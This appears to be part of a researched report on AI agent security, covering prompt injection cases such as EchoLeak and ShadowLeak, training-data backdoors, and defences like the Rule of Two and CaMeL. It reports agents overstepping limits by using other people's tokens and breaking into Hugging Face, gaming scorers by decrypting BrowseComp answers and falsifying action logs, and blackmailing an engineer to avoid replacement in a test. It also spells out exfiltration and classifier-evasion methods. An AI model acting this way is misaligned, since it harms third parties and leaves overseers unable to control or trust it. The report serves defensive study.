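| Trained-in knowledge | The ability to understand the stranger's instructions and recognise which messages matter |
| Search | The planted message, and then the confidential ones |
| Summary | A few useful sentences from a long correspondence |
| Action | Delivery to the stranger |

The stranger needed only the user's email address and a guess at a topic she might ask about. The assistant already had access to her mailbox, so the stranger didn't have to get her password or read through her emails.

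### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something worth stealing and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

A single tool may supply more than one part. The mailbox supplies all three, because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send replies. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* explains that web browsing supplies two, because a page can contain the attacker's instructions and the agent can send data out by visiting a web address that includes it. An agent that only browses the web may therefore leak any private information its user has typed into the conversation.

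Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found such leaks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. These fixes don't protect users who combine tools from several suppliers, because one supplier's tool may provide a channel that another supplier has blocked.

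The trifecta covers data theft, but a planted instruction can do harm without any data leaving the system. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks a mailbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. This attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can change something, as do planted instructions that make an agent delete files or insert a security flaw into a program.

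Blocking every way to send data out of the mailbox would therefore prevent the theft of the contract but not the missed deadline. Preventing both requires designs that keep untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. Even a text-only model can cause some of the harm, because an attacker can distort the summaries it gives its user.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can add to the material it draws on by emailing an employee.

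*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of the researchers who found it. The email first had to reach Copilot's context. Microsoft used a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also made the email long, with sections on common workplace topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

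When an employee asked such a question, the email's instructions directed the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image when it displayed the answer, and this request sent the information outside the company. Microsoft had two further safeguards. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that passed requests on to other servers. The email also instructed the model never to mention it, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

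The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack depended on a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched, but not the rest of the company's files.

Copilot could send data out, even though it appeared only to answer questions, because the browser acted on part of its answer. A developer who checks only the list of tools can miss a channel like this.

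According to another post by Willison (2025), Aim reported the problem in January 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by 11 June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. It gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

A case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls the attack the first known prompt injection to take actual data from an AI system in commercial use. That seems too broad, given Willison's list of earlier leaks. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or tightly limited what could leak. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's own severity score supports the finding. EchoLeak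 is strong evidence that one email could defeat several safeguards in a major product, but not that criminals did this.

A later attack, ShadowLeak, more closely resembled the mailbox example. Researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it had access to a Gmail account and the web. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages, put what it found into a web address, and visit that address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The web request came from the AI provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected it.

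### Planted text on the public web in 2026

To find out whether anyone outside research was using such attacks, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software looked for phrases typical of planted instructions, a Gemini model judged whether they were out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection.

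Google published its findings in April 2026. Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI systems to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep them away. One page contained text meant to send agents to another page that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought these attacks were simple and unlikely to succeed, and found few signs that anyone had copied the advanced methods researchers had published.

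Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive. The base was small, so the increase may not be many pages. But the scan could have missed attacks, because it relied on known phrases and the archive leaves out most social media. It also didn't cover private email, which is how an attacker would reach the mailbox assistant.

Other evidence points more clearly to deliberate abuse. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, documented attacks planted in live websites. In one case from December 2025, a site used 24 injection techniques at once to get past an automated review of advertisements (*Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*). The security company Forcepoint also found planted instructions on the web, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection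 is taking hold in the wild*. By August, criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

These reports show that people other than researchers are trying to steer AI systems with planted text. They are much weaker evidence of how many attempts succeed or how much damage they do.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

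Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that would take over an agent. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use ordinary tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user in its final answer. The agents' logs could have revealed the attack, but the researchers point out that these are often too long and complicated for people to check.

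Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, which suggests a general weakness rather than separate mistakes.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks with a single planted text. This claim is a little too strong, because the rule about hiding the attack excluded some attacks that would have done harm openly, and a well-funded group might do better than volunteers competing for $40,000 in prizes.

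The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has repeated it several times in 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes several newer models' results on a Gray Swan benchmark. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

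| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published this comparison and its own models performed best, but an outside company built the test. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks used on their models in the competition. This helps them improve those models, but it may make later results look better if the new attacks resemble the old ones.

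Results also depend on what the agent is doing and on the safeguards around it. VentureBeat reports that an attacking program that adapts to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. The same model did much worse in a browser. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

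Opus 5 has the best browser result so far. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is an improvement, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Attackers also change their methods in response to a defence, which a fixed set of scenarios can't capture.

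### Repeated attempts

Even with a success rate of around 1%, an attacker can keep trying, because sending another email costs almost nothing. In an earlier test of its browser agent, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 63%:

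1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and a 99% chance in 460. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, an attacker would need nearly 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are easy to exploit and others may be impossible. In an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the attacker's chances, but most of these attacks still succeeded within 100 attempts.

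The number of attempts matters most when an attacker is after one particular person. An attacker who will accept any victim can send a single message to 10,000 people. At a 1% success rate, this would produce 100 thefts on average, but if all the recipients use the same assistant, the message may work on thousands of them or on none.

Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, especially if a user notices a dozen odd emails. But attackers can buy access to the same product, test their messages on their own account and send only the one that works, so the victim may see just one attempt.

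Training has made such attacks harder. Willison (2026) describes an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, and he credits developers' work on resisting them. He still advises against using an agent wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might succeed. OpenAI also calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

### Planted text that stays in the system

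A planted email usually affects one mailbox, but the same text can spread much further in a document store that many people's agents search, such as a company's internal guides. Anyone who can add or edit a document there can influence the answers to every question that retrieves it. The document can do harm without containing instructions. A false bank account number in a guide to paying suppliers could direct payments to a thief, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss it.

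The effect can also last beyond one task if an agent saves notes for later use. Greshake and colleagues described how a planted instruction could make a model copy it into memory, so that it would return in later conversations. The user would then have to find and delete the note as well as the original email.

Researchers often call this poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers attacks on document stores and on the data used for pre-training, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. Text planted in training data changes the model's weights, whereas text planted in a document store affects the model only while that text is in its context.

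### Steering through training text

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider can try to influence a model before it is trained. One aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

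Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described below. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

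The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The planted behaviour was harmless, as the models only produced nonsense when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning the model first. In a second set of experiments, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean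 text slowly weakened this backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when Llama's clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect more selectively than web pages. The researchers suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who write this data, but say that how practical this would be is less well studied.

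The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial model. The experiments didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives post-training, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The largest model was also small by commercial standards. A more complicated behaviour than producing nonsense might need more examples.

Filtering could help, but the attack needs so few documents that an attacker could plant extra ones to compensate. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which wasn't enough in these experiments, but an attacker who planted 1,000 would still have 400 left. Getting them into the training text may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

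### Backdoors in agents

Souly and colleagues did not study backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, leaving them to future work. Later evidence is still indirect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* examines how a hidden compromise could combine with an agent's access to data and tools. Its real cases include EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, in which the attacker's text reached the model through an email, not through its training. These cases show what a compromised agent could do, but not that poisoned web pages can produce one.

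Unlike the backdoors in these experiments, a backdoor in an agent would have to survive post-training and produce a tool call that fits the harness, although the attacker may not know which tools a future agent will have. The trigger would also have to reach the agent's context.

This last step might be the easiest, because an attacker could email the trigger or put it on a web page, combining the two kinds of attack. A filter that looks for planted instructions might miss the trigger, which could be a harmless-looking phrase with no instruction in it. This risk is plausible, but these studies don't demonstrate it in a working agent.

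### Comparing the two routes

| | Text the agent reads | Text in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who can email the user, publish a page the agent may visit or edit a document it searches | Anyone who can get enough documents into the text a developer collects |
| When it takes effect | As soon as the agent reads the text and follows it | After training, possibly months later, and for a backdoor only when the trigger appears |
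| Whom it can affect | Users whose agents read the text | Potentially every user of the model |
| How investigators can find it | By checking the retrieved text and the record of tool calls | By searching the training data or testing the model for a trigger they don't know |
| How to remove it | Delete the text and any copies in the agent's memory | Train the model further, or train a new one without the poisoned text |

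An attacker who plants text for an agent to read can test it on a current product and improve it the same day. An attacker who targets training data has to publish documents, hope a developer collects them and wait for the next model. If this attack fails, the attacker may never learn whether a filter removed the documents or post-training erased their effect.

Planted emails and pages are also easier to investigate than backdoors. A company that learns of a theft can find the email and see which tool calls followed it, if it or its AI provider kept the records. With a backdoor, the only clue in the model's context may be a phrase that means nothing to the investigator. Someone who knows the trigger can confirm the backdoor in seconds, but searching billions of training documents for an unknown trigger is far harder.

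Planted emails and web pages are a more urgent threat to agents now in use than poisoned training data. Researchers have repeatedly used them to steal data from commercial products, and people outside research have begun to try them. Poisoned training data would become a comparable threat if someone showed that a harmful backdoor survives post-training in a large commercial model and works through its tools. The 250 documents needed would then be little obstacle, because many people have posted more pages than that online.

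## Harmful actions that nobody asked for

An agent can do harm even when its user means well and nobody has planted any text. In the cases below, people gave an agent a task or a test and the agent found an unintended way to do it, unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, where people chose the targets and wanted the harm.

Suppose the mailbox assistant's user asks it to book a hotel in Leeds, but the company's booking site rejects her login. The assistant searches her mailbox for an explanation and finds an old message in which a manager sent her his password. It infers that the password probably still works and, without permission, logs in as the manager and books the room.

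The assistant started with a harmless goal and an obstacle. It then found information it could use to get round the obstacle, worked out how to use it, and acted. A filter that looks for instructions would not have caught the manager's message, because the message contained none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes very similar incidents within the company. The model had to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the chat service Slack and used it to post in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal programming work and found occasional incidents of the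 same kind, but it doesn't give a rate.

### The BrowseComp answers

BrowseComp is an OpenAI test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had solved two of them by working out which test it was taking and obtaining the protected answers. The table is based on The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*.

| What the model did | Main ability |
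|---|---|
| Searched for the answer across dozens of sites, in one case processing about 30 million tokens | Search |
| After hundreds of failed searches, inferred from the oddly specific question that it might come from a test | Synthesis |
| Recalled the names of tests for AI systems, starting with one called GAIA | Trained-in knowledge |
| Ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, then found BrowseComp and its public code | Search |
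| Worked out from the code how to unscramble the answers | Synthesis |
| Downloaded a readable copy of the file, then wrote and ran a program that unscrambled all 1,266 answers | Action |

The four abilities overlap, since writing the program also took knowledge from training, but the model needed all of them. Without a list of tests from training, it would have had little to search for, and it would have had trouble reading the answers if it couldn't run code.

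The model checked one unscrambled answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, for instance because a site required a login. In four cases, the model searched for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

Anthropic reported unintended solutions at rates of 0.24% for a single agent and 0.87% for a group of agents, in which a coordinator hands out work to others that search and run code. These rates seem to cover more than the two cases above. The corrections in the system card list three unintended solutions for the single agent and 11 for the group, which are 0.24% and 0.87% of 1,266 questions. The 11 probably include cases where an agent came across a leaked answer by accident, because Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Opus 4.6 still got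 eight of the 11 right in the rerun.

These numbers are too small to show that groups of agents are more likely to take such shortcuts. If each of the 14 cases had been equally likely to occur in either set-up, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. Anthropic found little difference for a second model, Sonnet 4.6, with nine unintended solutions from a single agent and 11 from a group.

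The flyingpenguin security blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the model didn't crack anything. The key was in the same public file as the scrambled answers, and the code for using it was public too. The scrambling only stopped search engines from indexing the answers. The model didn't get past the real barriers it met, such as logins.

This criticism is right about the encryption, and words like "cracked" overstate the feat. But the post identifies the way the model got around the simple controls as the interesting finding, and that finding doesn't depend on how hard the encryption was to break. The model switched from answering the question to finding the answer key without anyone suggesting it.

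Anthropic doesn't regard the episode as a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend), because it had put no restrictions on the search. The direct damage was also tiny, since correcting for the unintended solutions only lowered the group's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same behaviour is more serious when the information belongs to someone else.

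### Blackmail in a simulated mailbox

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on whether models would harm the organisation they worked for. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments as stress tests in simulated companies.

In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for an invented company. Willison's post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version, in which some emails imply that the company will soon replace the model and others imply that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. No email proposes blackmail. The harm comes from combining pieces of information, as it does when a person is identified from scattered facts, but here the model can also send a blackmail threat.

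Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In the main version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

These rates are very weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary offices. The researchers put the threat and the compromising secret in the same small mailbox and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. The setup resembled a predictable crime plot, and a model trained on crime novels might simply continue the story.

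When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This complicates the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, because we might then expect more blackmail in the runs where it concluded that it was in a test. But a model's written conclusion isn't a reliable guide to what determines its behaviour, and the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups at random.

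Newer results look much better. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the blackmail test and two related tests, on sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved at a rate close to zero in all three. However, Anthropic calls the blackmail scenario "fairly contrived", and the model's internal activity very often suggested that it had recognised a test, even when its written reasoning didn't mention one.

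To find out whether Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the test, Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition. Misbehaviour stayed near zero, but signs of recognition were still fairly common. (Anthropic may have overcounted these, since it counted a run if any one of 50 sampled points hinted at a test.) Training may have taught Opus 4.6 not to blackmail people, or it may have taught the model to recognise this kind of story. The experiment makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

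### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI agents, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's account, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

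The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents bypassed both limits through weaknesses in an internal service for installing software.

Many of the agents had tasks that they probably couldn't solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. This grew into a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

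The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without exploiting the flaws. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. METR considers learning about the scorer a more important motive than stealing answers, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

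OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. They had drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from a genuine source. In a text-only model, this mistake would have led to a wrong answer about how a test works, but here it helped to cause a break-in at another company.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the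 break-in, and said the events didn't affect its customers' data.

The agents seem to have understood what they were doing, judging by the parts of their reasoning (the text that a model writes while it works out what to do) that OpenAI and METR have published. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to weigh this against reaching its goal. Early reports had suggested otherwise. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. The employee may be right that the agent didn't aim to destroy anything, but the rest of the claim looks wrong.

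A minority of agents resisted. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and left, and others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop transfers of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent paused because its task didn't cover real outside systems, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

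METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about the incident, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where marked in the text.

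### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran seven models on simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

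| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong in this way, but the 19 actions aren't independent, since most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI tools, to run files it sent them. Separately, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

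The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert. It admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents didn't have to break out of anything. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes, including the agents' persistence, their internet access and the lack of an instruction not to target real people. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But these mistakes can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge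 properly.

### Three explanations

An agent may take a harmful step because it has misread the scope of its task, because training rewarded it for the measured result, or because it has a goal of its own. An incident may have more than one of these causes. Clearer instructions should fix the first problem, while the second calls for changes to training. A model with a harmful goal of its own might follow instructions only while it is being watched.

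Some agents may have **misread the scope** of their task. This explanation fits BrowseComp best, because the instructions were to find the answer on the web, and the answer key was on the web. It may also fit the AISI runs, where agents in a simulated network could have taken real people for part of the simulation. AISI's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), leaves open how far the model recognised that they were real. The agent's attempt to make earlier activity look harmless suggests that it expected objections, but an agent playing an attacker in a fictional exercise might do the same.

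If models caused harm mainly by misreading the scope of their tasks, clear limits should prevent most of it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. It cheated on 50% of them with minimal instructions, and on 23% when it was told not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks. The instructions more than halved the cheating but did not eliminate it.

OpenAI reports a much larger effect. In a test it built after the incident, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. OpenAI changed both the instructions and the harness, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a clearer scope.

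The explanation fails for many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because they noted in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. It also fails in the case of the GitHub token, because Opus 4.6 knew the token belonged to another person.

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including shortcuts the developer didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. The false Wikipedia reference that WebGPT's developers warned about would have been an example.

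The Hugging Face incident provides the strongest evidence for this explanation. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software used an unknown flaw to copy the original, and received a high reward.

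During the attack, the agents also focused on the score. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. In every case METR examined, their written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. They showed no interest in hiding that reasoning.

This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. OpenAI found that the behaviour became more common during training, but this doesn't show that the reward caused the attack. A proper test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the shortcuts and run it on the same tasks. METR couldn't check the claim because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

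Some of the agents' behaviour also doesn't fit a simple pursuit of reward. Several risked or ruined their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would have lowered their scores. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as an extension of training in which agents were allowed to work together. A habit of helping other agents could explain the sacrifices as well, and METR found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help "peers".

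An agent might pursue a goal of its own, such as staying in operation, that neither its instructions nor the score called for. The most direct evidence comes from the blackmail experiments, in which some models blackmailed the engineer to avoid being replaced. But those experiments used an artificial situation and older models, and the near-zero blackmail rates for Opus 4.6 suggest that making models more capable doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour.

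The 2026 incidents offer little support for this explanation. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the challenge they had been given. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' collective projects mostly served to get passing scores on impossible tasks.

In one partial exception, OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. The agents picked up this new aim from one another, so it probably wasn't a lasting goal from training. It still led them away from their assigned tasks, and someone who had checked only their original instructions would not have predicted it.

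The main evidence here is the models' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what drives their behaviour. METR also didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies in late July, just before its investigation began, to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, which would give investigators plenty of cases to compare.

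## Limiting the combination of capabilities

Better training and clearer instructions make an agent less likely to choose a harmful step, but they don't rule it out. Developers can also design the software around the model so that a bad choice does less damage. They can take an ability away from the agent, keep untrusted text from determining its actions, or check those actions before the software carries them out. Nearly all of these measures make the agent less useful.

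### Removing a capability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't work without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

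Property C is broader than the third part of the trifecta because it includes changing state as well as sending data out. Marking a message as read changes state, so the rule also covers the fake marketing email that hid a contract deadline from the user.

The mailbox assistant has all three properties. Its developer could restrict any one of them to stop the stranger from stealing the contract details.

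| Property restricted | What the developer changes | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant opens only messages from people she trusts, and gets train times from one approved site | The stranger's message never enters the context | Messages from new contacts and most of the web |
| B | The assistant can't read her mailbox | It has nothing confidential to send | The whole task, because the meeting time is in her messages |
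| C | The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients or after she approves the draft, and can't write its own web requests | The email to the stranger doesn't go out | Free web search, and the time it takes to check drafts |

The restriction on web requests follows Meta's example of a travel assistant, which can visit only web addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has put together itself.

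An agent can also switch properties during a session, as long as no attack can get from A through B to C. The mailbox assistant could look up every morning train to Leeds, then disconnect from the web and open the mailbox. It would choose a train after reading that the meeting starts at nine. The user would still have to approve the email to Priya.

The rule works only if the developer has noticed every property the agent has. Copilot appeared to have only A and B, but EchoLeak used image loading to supply C. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't stop an agent from making mistakes, giving false information or helping attackers, and that a user may approve a request without reading it.

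### Separating reading from deciding

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from controlling how the agent uses them. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL improves on a design he proposed in 2023.

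Willison's design uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that text. The software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving its contents.

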